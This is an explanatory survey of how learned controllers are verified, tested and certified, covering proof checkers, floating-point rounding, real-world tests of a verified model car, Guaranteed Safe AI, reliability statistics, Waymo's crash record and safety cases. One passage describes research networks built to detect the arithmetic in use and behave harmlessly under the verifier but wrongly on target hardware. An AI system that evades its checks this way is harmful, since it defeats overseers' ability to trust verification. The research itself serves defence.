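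Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, combined Marabou with a standard logic solver to produce proofs that a separate program, Carcara, can check with exact arithmetic. On 180 ACAS Xu problems, the combined verifier proved 110 properties. Carcara accepted 98 of the proofs and ran out of time or memory on 11. The remaining proof contained a step that the verifier had marked as unjustified because its arithmetic looked unstable there. NeuralSAT proved 135 properties on the same set and was much faster, but it writes less detailed proofs, and its checker, which uses floating-point arithmetic, confirmed only 58 of the proofs.

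Across four problem sets, more than 99% of the proofs that Carcara finished checking were valid. One set consists of safety certificates for control tasks. The verifier produced proofs for ten of these properties in its best configuration. Six passed, two had gaps and two were invalid, so this set accounted for four of the five faulty proofs in the whole experiment. The verifier's verdict was wrong on one control problem, for which plain Marabou had found a counterexample. The proof had gaps where the error could have arisen, as it should if the method works. Ten problems are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that numerical trouble may be more common in control than the overall figure implies.

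These proofs begin after the verifier has preprocessed the network, so the checker would miss a bug in preprocessing. They also don't cover the bound-propagation shortcuts that make the leading verifiers fast. The proofs' size is another obstacle, although *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports removing 37% to 82% of a proof on average, while increasing verification time by 7% to 20%.

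The checker can also be wrong. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's original checker was built into Marabou and used floating-point arithmetic, so it was open to the kind of error it was meant to catch. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) presents a replacement with exact arithmetic and a formally verified core, but Isac and colleagues note that it lacks basic optimisations and handles only small networks. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (2026) also separates computing from checking, for continuous-time plants. One program computes where the plant can go and records a certificate, and a second program, proved sound in Lean, checks the certificate.

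### Networks that run in floating point

A checked proof of this kind still concerns a network that computes with exact numbers, but the installed network uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. In single precision, $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ comes to 0 because the format cannot represent $2^{24} + 1$ and rounds it to $2^{24}$. If the order is $2^{24} - 2^{24} + 1$, the answer is 1. A network adds thousands of products in an order that depends on the processor and the software library.

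Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such rounding can make a network violate a property that has been proved. They used two image-recognition networks and a verifier that, in principle, either proves a claim or finds a counterexample. They adjusted the brightness of ordinary pictures until the verifier could only just prove that no small change would alter the network's answer. They then ran the networks using five standard implementations and searched for a permitted change that did alter the answer, finding one in 82 of 320 attempts. Although the weights and proofs were the same for every implementation, the results differed widely. The search succeeded in 32 of 64 attempts against a fast method that rounds more roughly, and in 8 of 64 against the best of the five.

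A looser verifier could not prove anything about these borderline images, so its looseness happened to prevent false proofs caused by rounding error. Jia and Rinard designed a network that made this verifier produce a false proof too.

A later study, Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), finds the same pattern in a certifier that has formally verified code and computes in exact fractions. On three ordinary networks, Murray could refute some of its certificates, but only for changes to the image of about two millionths or less. His search found no failures at the sizes people care about. He then altered a digit-recognition network by adding huge constants that cancel exactly in real arithmetic but not in floating point. The altered network still recognised 98.33% of test images, against 98.40% before. The certifier certified 9,549 of the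 10,000 images, and Murray refuted 24 of those certificates. For a network that classifies photographs, he refuted 370, or 7.9%.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. A hostile supplier can use these rounding differences to make a network behave harmlessly in the verifier but give wrong answers on the target hardware. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable.

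An honestly trained controller is in much less danger. One can treat rounding as another disturbance, and the two-piece proof of the scalar example tolerates disturbances of up to 0.2, vastly more than rounding would produce in a network that small. A certifier can rely on this margin only if someone has bounded the rounding error for the arithmetic that the product will use. Murray supplies such a bound for one class of networks and proves it correct with a proof assistant. The check takes milliseconds per image and costs few certificates, except on the photographs. (The program that runs it is an unverified Python implementation, so a gap between proof and code remains even here.)

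Jia and Rinard suggest removing the discrepancy instead, by rounding intermediate results so coarsely that small differences between implementations disappear. Bak and Tran's collision-avoidance controller, which rounds its inputs to a grid, should also largely avoid the problem, as long as the onboard arithmetic is the same as in their analysis.

### The code around the proof

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) is the best-known study of verified software in use. It reviewed and tested three systems that keep shared data consistent across several computers, all of which their developers had proved correct. The study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to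 the operating system and the network, three in the specifications, and two in the verification tools.

Most of the bugs in the connecting layer came from false assumptions about the surroundings, for instance about whether a message can arrive twice. So the proofs had worked as intended, and the remaining bugs were concentrated in a small amount of code that a reviewer could read, which helps in deciding where to test.

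Learned controllers have interfaces of the same kind. Suppose the state in the scalar example is a speed error in metres per second, and the sensor code passes it to the network in kilometres per hour. The network then receives $3.6x$ and responds with $-2.16x$, so the loop becomes

$$x' = 1.1x - 2.16x = -1.06x.$$

The error changes sign and grows by 6% at every step. The network and the plant are identical to those in the proof.

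Another interface lies between the training software and the verifier, which usually receives an exported copy of the network. *TorchLean* (2026) removes this interface by using a single Lean definition both to run the network and to prove properties of it. It cannot prevent errors caused by a sensor that reports in the wrong unit.

### When the plant is not the one in the proof

Now suppose that the code is right, but the plant's true coefficient is 1.7 instead of 1.1. The network still commands $-0.6x$, and the loop becomes

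$$x' = 1.7x - 0.6x = 1.1x.$$

A state that starts at 0.5 leaves the supposedly invariant range after eight steps and keeps growing. The proof contains no error, but it assumes a plant that does not exist.

The proof can allow for some uncertainty about the coefficient. If the true value is $a$, the plant differs from the model by $(a - 1.1)x$, which is at most $|a - 1.1|$ in size when $|x| \le 1$. The two-piece proof tolerates disturbances up to 0.2, so it covers every plant with $a$ between 0.9 and 1.3. A ten-piece proof raises the upper limit to about 1.54. No proof can go beyond 1.6 with this controller, because the range is invariant only up to that value. Someone still has to measure the plant to confirm that $a$ lies in the covered interval. That is easy in this example, because a single test from $x = 1$ with no command would show a next state of 1.7 instead of 1.1. It is harder for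 real plants, which have many coefficients, some of which change with wear and weather.

### A verified car in a real hallway

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, carried out the whole sequence with a model racing car. The car drives along a corridor and round a right-angled bend at up to about 2.4 metres per second. Its only sensor is a lidar, which measures distances by laser, and a network turns the readings into steering commands. The team wrote equations for the car and for the distance each laser ray should report, given the walls, and trained the networks in a simulator built on those equations. They set out to prove that the car, starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre strip, would stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds.

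The lidar has 1,081 rays, but the verifier could handle 21 comfortably and 41 only barely. It spent only about a tenth of its running time on the network and most of the rest on the car and the lidar. The team trained twelve controllers with 21 rays and verified ten of them. To keep the approximations tight, the verifier cut the starting strip into slices, usually 0.5 centimetres wide and sometimes 0.2. Each slice took between one and six hours on average.

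They then drove every controller ten times in a real hallway of the same dimensions, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then with nothing covered. The totals below combine their reported results.

| Controllers | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, hallway unmodified |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified with 0.5 cm slices | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
| Three verified with 0.2 cm slices | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
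| Two that the verifier could not prove safe | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The proof relied on a lidar model that left out reflection faults, in which a laser ray bounces off a shiny surface and the sensor reports open space where there is a wall. The model was otherwise accurate, with more than 90% of the remaining rays falling within five centimetres of its prediction. One verified controller was safe in nine of ten runs when the hallway's shiny surfaces were covered, and in none when they were uncovered. Some runs in the covered hallway also ended in crashes, which the team traced to lidar faults they had been unable to eliminate.

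Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlated strongly with safe behaviour where the hallway resembled the model, but their figures support a weaker claim. The verified controllers were safe in 90 of 100 runs there, and the two unverified controllers did at least as well. The experiment therefore gives no sign that having a proof made a controller safer in the hallway. The proof attempts for the unverified controllers may have failed only because the verifier's approximations were too loose.

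In the unmodified hallway, controllers that were easier to verify seem to have done better, but the training algorithm may explain this. The six controllers trained with the newer of two algorithms all passed verification with 0.5 cm slices and were safe in 50 of 60 runs. Only one of the six trained with the older algorithm passed with slices that size, and it crashed in 8 of its 10 runs.

Simulation became informative once the team knew about the fault. They removed five rays near the bend in the simulator and reran four of the controllers, which were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. In the real hallway, the same four had zero, four, nine and nine safe runs out of ten. The team got the idea for this test from recordings of the crashes and could not have gotten it from the proofs. They could not train a controller that worked despite the missing rays, and left verifying one to future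 work.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The hallway, with flat walls and one moving object, is about as simple as a real environment gets. Some researchers want to extend proof to AI systems that act in the world at large. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and many colleagues, including Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex, proposes three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a checkable certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the model. Ivanov and colleagues had all three on a small scale. The proposal also allows for guarantees that bound the probability of harm instead of excluding it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme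 along these lines.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he added, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees about the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered pathogen. He also doubted that advances in AI would remove these obstacles in time.

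Supporters reply that the guarantee was always meant to be relative to a model. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered several critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). On this view, a model can be useful without being complete. It can be deliberately pessimistic or include uncertainty, as the interval for $a$ did above, and engineers have always certified machines using such models. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a guarantee requires perfect physics, but it is less convincing for open-ended tasks. A pessimistic interval helps when people know which quantity is uncertain, but in the hallway nobody had thought to include missing rays.

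Proofs now take less work to produce, as supporters of formal verification had argued they would. AI systems write machine-checked proofs millions of lines long, and Murray developed his formal proofs about rounding with AI assistance. But the long proofs are about mathematics, and none of their premises concern the physical world. Published proofs about closed loops still cover only small networks and a handful of state variables, so the reduction in work has not yet made much difference to the part of the problem Dickson described.

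A more recent proposal depends on the same premise. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, proves in Lean that a whole system meets its specification if every component keeps to its local rules and connecting components check each joint step before it happens. He proposes having copies of Lean check the steps while the system runs. He also points out that a system that refuses every task would satisfy a specification made only of prohibitions, so the specification has to list required behaviour too. He writes that using any of this requires proving that the implementation and its effects on the outside world correspond to the model. People can attempt such a proof for software, but for effects on the outside world the correspondence has to rest at least partly on observation.

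Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring for model errors during operation and switching to a safer fallback when observations contradict the model. In the hallway, this would have worked some of the time. A lidar ray that shows open space in the middle of a long straight wall contradicts the model, so the car could stop. Near the bend, where the missing rays caused the failures, the lidar also shows open space when it points down the next corridor, so a missing ray there would not necessarily contradict the model.

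## Testing, simulation and service records

The team with the model racing car discovered the lidar fault by driving the car, after they had finished the proofs. Only tests and service records give direct evidence about the physical machine, including faults that nobody has thought of. If a fault shows up in one run out of five, ten runs will probably reveal it. But certifying an airliner also involves failures that may happen once in a billion hours, and tests reveal very little about those.

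### What a run without failures supports

Suppose that a controller fails at random, at a constant but unknown average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that it runs for $t$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda t}$. If a tester runs it for $t$ hours and sees no failure, she can work out which rate would have made this result only 5% likely:

$$e^{-\lambda t} = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{t} \approx \frac{3}{t}.$$

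If a system runs for $t$ hours without failing, statisticians say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below $3/t$ per hour, because a higher rate would give less than a 5% chance of a clean run. To support a rate of one failure per billion hours, $t$ has to be about three billion hours, which is 342,000 years for a single unit or 342 years for a thousand units running continuously. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/t$, so the tester has to run for 58% longer to make the same claim.

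The 95% describes the test and not the controller. As with the Miller–Rabin test, how probable a bad controller is after a clean run also depends on what one believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe that prior belief by a standard family of distributions with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another $t$ hours is

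$$\left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^{a}.$$

A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally credible, corresponds to $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. It gives a probability of $t_0/(t_0 + t)$ that a controller that has run for $t_0$ hours without failing will run for another $t$ without failing. This is one half when $t = t_0$, so a controller with 1,000 failure-free hours has an even chance of another 1,000, and an assessor who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours must first observe a billion.

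When $a = 1$, $b$ works like a number of failure-free hours that the assessor credits to the design before the test begins. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the goal is an even chance of running a million hours without failure, and the test lasts only 1,000 hours. The formula gives that chance only if $b$ was already 999,000, so the test supplies a thousandth of the hours behind the assessor's final belief.

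Strong prior belief needs grounds of its own, and the record of the development method is an obvious candidate. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if $n$ earlier projects have all succeeded and nothing else is known, the next will succeed with probability $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes there is still a 1 in 12 chance of failure, and this assumes that the new project is of the same kind as the old ones. (Good reason to think that the design has no faults at all would help much more.)

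None of this makes the one-in-a-billion target unreasonable. Littlewood and Strigini note that it amounts to a chance of about 0.1 that such a failure ever happens in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which implies about 100 million flight hours. Even if the whole fleet completed its service life without this failure, its record would support only an upper bound of $3 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, 30 times the target, so it could not confirm that the target had been met.

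### Repairing faults and duplicating programs

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA independently reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a target failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight, or $10^{-10}$ per hour. If a system only just meets that target, the average time to a first failure is $10^{10}$ hours. That is 1.14 million years for one unit, or 114 years for 10,000 units tested together, and they remark that cost rarely allows more than ten.

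They then asked whether developers could reach the target sooner by repairing faults as they find them. A reliability growth model uses the failures seen so far to estimate the failure rate after the latest repair. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cuts the chance by a factor of about four. For a system that takes ten inputs a second, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the target, and finding the last one would take 340,000 years. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to appear and removing it lowers the failure rate by less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

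Repairs can also add new faults, and there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. This is a particular worry for neural networks because repairing one usually means training it further, which can change every weight and therefore the network's behaviour in situations unrelated to the failure.

Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider versions that each run once a second and fail once in a million executions. If the failures are independent, the chance that two versions fail together within an hour is about $10^{-8}$. If they are not, it could be as high as about $10^{-2}$. To establish independence by experiment, a tester would have to show that joint failures are as rare as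 the system's target failure rate requires, which takes the same impossibly long test.

Independent failure is also implausible. Experiments with separately written programs found some gain in reliability, but much less than independence would give. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. Two networks trained on the same recordings would also share any gaps in them.

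Butler and Finelli find one exception, for systems that act rarely. If a system acts only once a day and a computer can test each case in a tenth of a second, the test takes 1.3 years instead of a million. Flight controls take ten or more inputs a second, so testing them this way would be no faster.

### How many miles a car would need

For cars, the natural measure is miles driven, with human drivers as the comparison. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the failure-free bound and two more demanding tests to the 2013 American rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

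| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

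The mileage in the last row also gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the test would need 215 billion miles. The human death rate would also change during such a long test. In 1994, for example, it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles.

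The software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year figure for the second row "just silly" in a mailing-list exchange, because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would need only 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether a company can justify mass operation before it begins. Jones's 100,000 cars would already be on the road. The reply seems right, but it also means that the case for a new kind of vehicle will partly depend on its early riders and the people who drive near them.

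Strigini thinks it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the developers' existing confidence. In *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) offer a cautious way of taking such prior knowledge into account, but still find that some targets are too high to verify in practice.

### Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing

Several methods get more out of each trial, but each needs an extra assumption. Importance sampling makes failures common in simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let $f(x)$ be the probability density of a disturbance $x$ in reality and $g(x)$ the density from which the tester draws. The estimated failure probability from $N$ runs is

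$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ causes failure}]\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

Suppose a controller fails whenever a gust from the left exceeds five standard deviations. If gusts are normally distributed, this happens about once in 3.5 million runs, so estimating the failure rate to within about 10% takes about 350 million ordinary runs. If the tester instead draws gusts from a distribution centred at five standard deviations, about half the runs fail. Each failure is given a very small weight to correct for the oversampling, and 570 runs give the same accuracy.

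The tester has to know $f$ in its far tail, where there are hardly any measurements. If the real standard deviation is 10% larger than she assumed, the true failure rate is nearly ten times her estimate. She also has to know where the failures are. If the controller fails just as often in gusts from the right, her runs will practically never include such a gust, and she will report half the true rate with no sign of the error in her results.

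Adaptive stress testing searches for such failures. A search program, often trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the disturbances in a simulation. It is rewarded for causing a failure and penalized for each improbable choice, so it looks for the most likely way the controller can fail. Bak and Tran's backward search is exhaustive rather than adaptive, but it illustrates why a directed search is worthwhile, since it found a near-collision at a speed where their random simulations had produced none.

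A failure found by search is a definite counterexample in the simulator, and engineers can study it. A search that finds nothing supports a much weaker conclusion, because nobody knows how likely it was to find a failure if one existed. Fifty years of failed searches for a fast 3-SAT algorithm have the same weakness as evidence that no such algorithm exists.

### Methods that need no model of the disturbances

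The scenario approach and conformal prediction require only that the tester's trials be drawn from the same source as future ones, so she does not need to know $f$.

In the scenario approach, an engineer chooses a design that works in all of $N$ randomly drawn scenarios and wants to know how often it will fail in a new one. If the design problem is convex (roughly, it has no false optima) and has $d$ adjustable numbers, then

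$$P(\text{failure probability} > \varepsilon) \le \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\, \varepsilon^i (1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

With $d = 1$, for example when the engineer sets a limit at the largest overspeed in $N$ drives, the right-hand side is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. This is the failure-free bound, with $\varepsilon \approx 3/N$ at 95% confidence. With ten adjustable numbers the bound rises to about $15.7/N$, because a design tuned to the scenarios does better on them than on new ones. A neural network has thousands of weights and its training is not convex, so this theorem does not cover it. An engineer could still use the theorem for one or two settings around a finished network, such as a safety margin.

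Conformal prediction relies on ranks. Suppose a tester records the largest overspeed in each of 999 drives, then makes one more drive. If the order of the drives makes no difference, the new drive's largest overspeed is equally likely to have any rank among the thousand, so the chance that it exceeds all the others is at most 1 in 1,000. This holds for any controller and any distribution of overspeeds.

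The result looks three times better than $3/N$, but it is an average over all the sets of 999 drives that the tester might have collected. It is also an average over conditions, so the guarantee still holds if one drive in a thousand takes place in fog and the controller overspeeds badly in all of those. Successive moments of a single drive do not satisfy the condition about order, so the tester has to count whole drives, not seconds. To reach one in a billion by ranking, she would need about a billion drives.

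### What generalisation bounds are worth

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a trained model can do on new examples than on the ones it has seen. One of the simplest considers every network that the training could have produced. If there are $M$ of them, then with 95% confidence

$$\text{error on new examples} \le \text{error on training examples} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln 20}{2N}}.$$

An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. If each is stored in 32 bits, $M$ is $2^{416{,}000}$. With a million training examples, the square root is 0.38, so a network that made no mistakes in training might still be wrong 38% of the time. With 100,000 examples, it exceeds 1 and the bound rules out no error rate. Sharper bounds exist, but testing the network on a million new examples without an error would limit its error rate to three in a million, and this requires no theory of training.

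Between 2019 and 2021 EASA examined such guarantees in two joint studies with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software. The first investigated how well networks generalise, and the second examined how the guarantees carry over from the development computers to the aircraft. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) say that any guarantee on unseen data requires the inputs in service to match the data distribution identified during development. Their safety assessment therefore adds runtime monitoring and filtering of the network's output to the guarantees. A certifier can use the bounds as one premise among several, but somebody has to keep checking in service that they still apply.

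They also warn that evaluating several models on the same test set may invalidate the guarantees unless developers control this carefully. If a team fixes 100 candidate networks in advance and keeps one that passes all $N$ tests, the bound rises only from $3/N$ to $7.6/N$. No such simple correction applies if the team looks at the failures, retrains and tests again on the same examples. EASA later made generalisation guarantees one of three themes in MLEAP, a two-year research project, so it evidently did not consider the matter settled.

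### Three billion hours in a simulator

Computing power has changed one part of the argument from 1993. A million simulators running at real-time speed, or a thousand running a thousand times faster, would get through three billion hours in about four months. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that very extensive simulated testing has become feasible, but argue that other doubts then become more important, such as whether one can trust the simulation set-up and the test oracle, the program that decides whether each run counts as a failure.

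These doubts soon outweigh the statistics. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the simulator reproduces rare failures correctly, and thinks that if it does not, the true rate could be $10^{-5}$ per hour. The remaining 1% alone contributes

$$0.01 \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-7}$$

to her estimate of the chance of failure in the next hour. That is a hundred times the target, and further hours in the same simulator will not reduce it. What would help is comparing the simulator with the real system, but such comparisons are quickest to reveal errors in ordinary conditions, and the failures in question are rare. In the hallway, the lidar model had been accurate to within five centimetres for most rays and left out the reflections that caused the crashes.

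### Waymo's driving record

Waymo's robotaxis in American cities have by far the best-documented service record of any system of this kind. When Kalra and Paddock wrote in 2016, Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles, too few to compare its injury rate with that of human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. This record covers the whole driving system, including the sensors, software, vehicle and remote staff who advise the car in unusual situations, so it does not show how safe any one learned component is.

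The comparison covers only surface streets because Waymo has limited freeway mileage. The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, and Waymo weights it towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo counts every crash in which its car hit something or was hit, whoever was at fault. The figures below are crashes per million miles.

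| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals from crash counts. The first row corresponds to about 183 crashes, where the benchmark predicts 1,024. If the benchmark is treated as exact, the interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. For serious injuries, there were about three crashes against 58 predicted, and the interval is about 85% to 99%. Chance therefore does not plausibly explain either reduction.

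The remaining doubts are about the benchmark and the counting. Only about two thirds of human drivers' injury crashes are reported to the police, and Waymo corrects for this in the injury row but not in the other two, which probably understates its advantage there. However, it may overstate its advantage in serious crashes, because it leaves a crash out of that category if it cannot get the police report in time. If three such crashes proved serious, the reduction would fall from 95% to 90%. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers in cars of every age. That is the right comparison for judging how robotaxis affect safety on today's roads, but sober drivers in new cars would be a tougher benchmark.

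Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, describe the method in a peer-reviewed journal, but much of this research comes from Waymo's own staff. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, made its own assessment. Its researchers went through the crash reports that companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and non-crashes, and judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. Injury crashes were 81% lower, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. (Waymo's page quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading of research partners, so the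 two organisations are not strangers.)

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, on a small sample. In Waymo's own table, injury crashes in San Francisco are down by 90%. The two San Francisco figures are not directly comparable, because IIHS also counted crashes without injuries and covered an earlier period, but the gap is a reason to check which outcome a headline percentage refers to.

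IIHS was more critical of the federal reporting system than of Waymo. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate crash rates for its competitors. They think the current system is inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

Deaths are still too rare to judge. Waymo does not list them separately, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison. At the national rate from 2013, one would expect about 2.96 deaths in 271.3 million miles of human driving, so even a record with none would have fallen just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. (Their rate includes freeways and rural roads, so the comparison is rough.)

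Finer divisions of the data have the same problem. The table for Atlanta shows no serious-injury crashes, a reduction of "100%", but human drivers would be expected to have only about two in the 8.6 million miles driven there, with a 15% chance of none. Even the total mileage is small by aviation's standards. At 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours. That many hours without a failure would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ per hour, and this bound is nearly 300 times the target for an airliner.

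### When past trials stop counting

All these calculations assume that the future resembles the trials. Strigini grants that this assumption is normally wrong but defends the calculations as a best case. If a claim fails even when conditions stay the same as in the trials, it is certainly too optimistic.

Crash rates vary with the operating domain. Human drivers in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo operates have about four times as many serious-injury crashes per mile as those in its part of Phoenix, so a rate measured in one city is a poor guide to the rate in another, for human and automated drivers alike. None of Waymo's cities in the comparison gets much snow, so its record is hardly evidence about driving in snow. A certifier should confine any claim based on that record to an operational design domain like the one where the cars drove.

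Trials may also depend on one another. Suppose a team flies 1,000 tests, 100 in each of ten kinds of weather, and whether the controller fails depends entirely on the weather. The team has effectively run only ten trials, so the bound is about 26% rather than 0.3%. A fleet has the same problem because every car runs the same software. If a storm floods a city, hundreds of cars encounter the same unfamiliar situation within an hour, and if one responds wrongly, the others probably will too.

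Strictly speaking, each software update starts a new service record. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, as researchers have long done for features such as automatic braking, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how robotaxis have affected road safety so far, but it gives weaker evidence about the current release. Human drivers would have about four serious-injury crashes in 20 million miles. If a release covered that distance without any, this would suggest that it is no worse than human drivers, but could not show that the update had preserved a 95% reduction in such crashes.

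Waymo therefore uses a safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough before deploying it, and later uses the crash data to check that process. Miles driven before an update can count as evidence for the new release only if there is an argument, based on other evidence, that the update did not make the driving worse.

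## Combining proof and evidence in a safety case

An argument that an update did no harm belongs in a safety case, where engineers also connect proofs about a model to measurements of the machine. The scalar loop is small enough to show a whole case. With a disturbance $w$ it becomes

$$x' = 1.1x - 0.6x + w = 0.5x + w.$$

If $|x| \le 1$ and $|w| \le 0.5$, then $|x'| \le 0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, so a state that starts between $-1$ and 1 stays there. To claim this of a real machine, someone has to establish everything in the left column of the table below. Suppose an assessor has the confidence shown in the right column.

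| What has to be true | Grounds | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The equation keeps the state in range for disturbances up to 0.5 | proof | 0.9999 |
| The plant's coefficient is 1.1 | measurements of the plant | 0.99 |
| Disturbances in service never exceed 0.5 | recorded disturbances | 0.95 |
| The installed network computes $-0.6x$ | tests on the on-board processor | 0.99 |
| The sensor reports the true state | calibration | 0.98 |

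### Reasoning steps and evidential steps

Rushby distinguishes logic from epistemology. The step from the five rows to the claim about the machine is logic, and a program could check it. Whether the rows are true is a question of epistemology. *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2020) turns this distinction into a rule for building the argument. A reasoning step derives a claim from other claims and must be deductive. An evidential step derives a claim from tests, measurements or reviews. Assessors weigh that evidence and, if it passes a threshold, treat the claim as a premise.

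In a safety case, a proof about the controller belongs with the evidence. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a method for writing and judging safety cases that keeps long derivations out of the argument. The case includes the claim that a piece of code meets its specification, and cites the verification as evidence, along with reasons to trust the verification tool. This seems right, because verifiers have often "proved" false claims.

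The demand for deductive steps is more controversial. An engineer may argue that an aircraft is safe because the team has dealt with every hazard on its list, but this argument fails if the list is incomplete. Most writers on safety cases accept such a step as inductive. Rushby instead makes it deductive by adding the claim that the list is complete, and supports that claim with evidence about how the team searched for hazards. This does not reduce the doubt, but it gives reviewers an explicit claim to challenge.

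Philosophers of science call this the problem of provisos. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its temperature, provided that nobody is hammering on one end, and the list of such conditions is endless. Rushby concedes that nobody can be sure of having listed every proviso, but he prefers a team that commits to a list over one that leaves them unspecified. For the racing car in the hallway, his rule would have required a claim that the lidar model covered every way the sensor could go wrong. The team could hardly have supported that claim, and a reviewer would have had a reason to ask about shiny surfaces, though she might not have thought of them either.

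### Indefeasibility

Rushby takes his standard for a finished case from epistemology. In an example from Bertrand Russell, a woman looks at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and correctly concludes that it is two o'clock. She has a reason for her belief, but she would lose that reason if she learned that the clock had stopped. A justification is indefeasible if no information exists that would undermine it. Only an omniscient assessor could establish that, so in practice Rushby asks only that nobody can imagine new information that would change the decision.

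Assessors can manage thin evidence, but they have to rule out evidence whose basis is broken. A thousand tests are thinner evidence than ten thousand, and a team can fix this by running more tests or by adding an analysis that covers all executions but only some properties. If the test oracle misjudges results, or the team tested a different version of the software, running more tests would not help.

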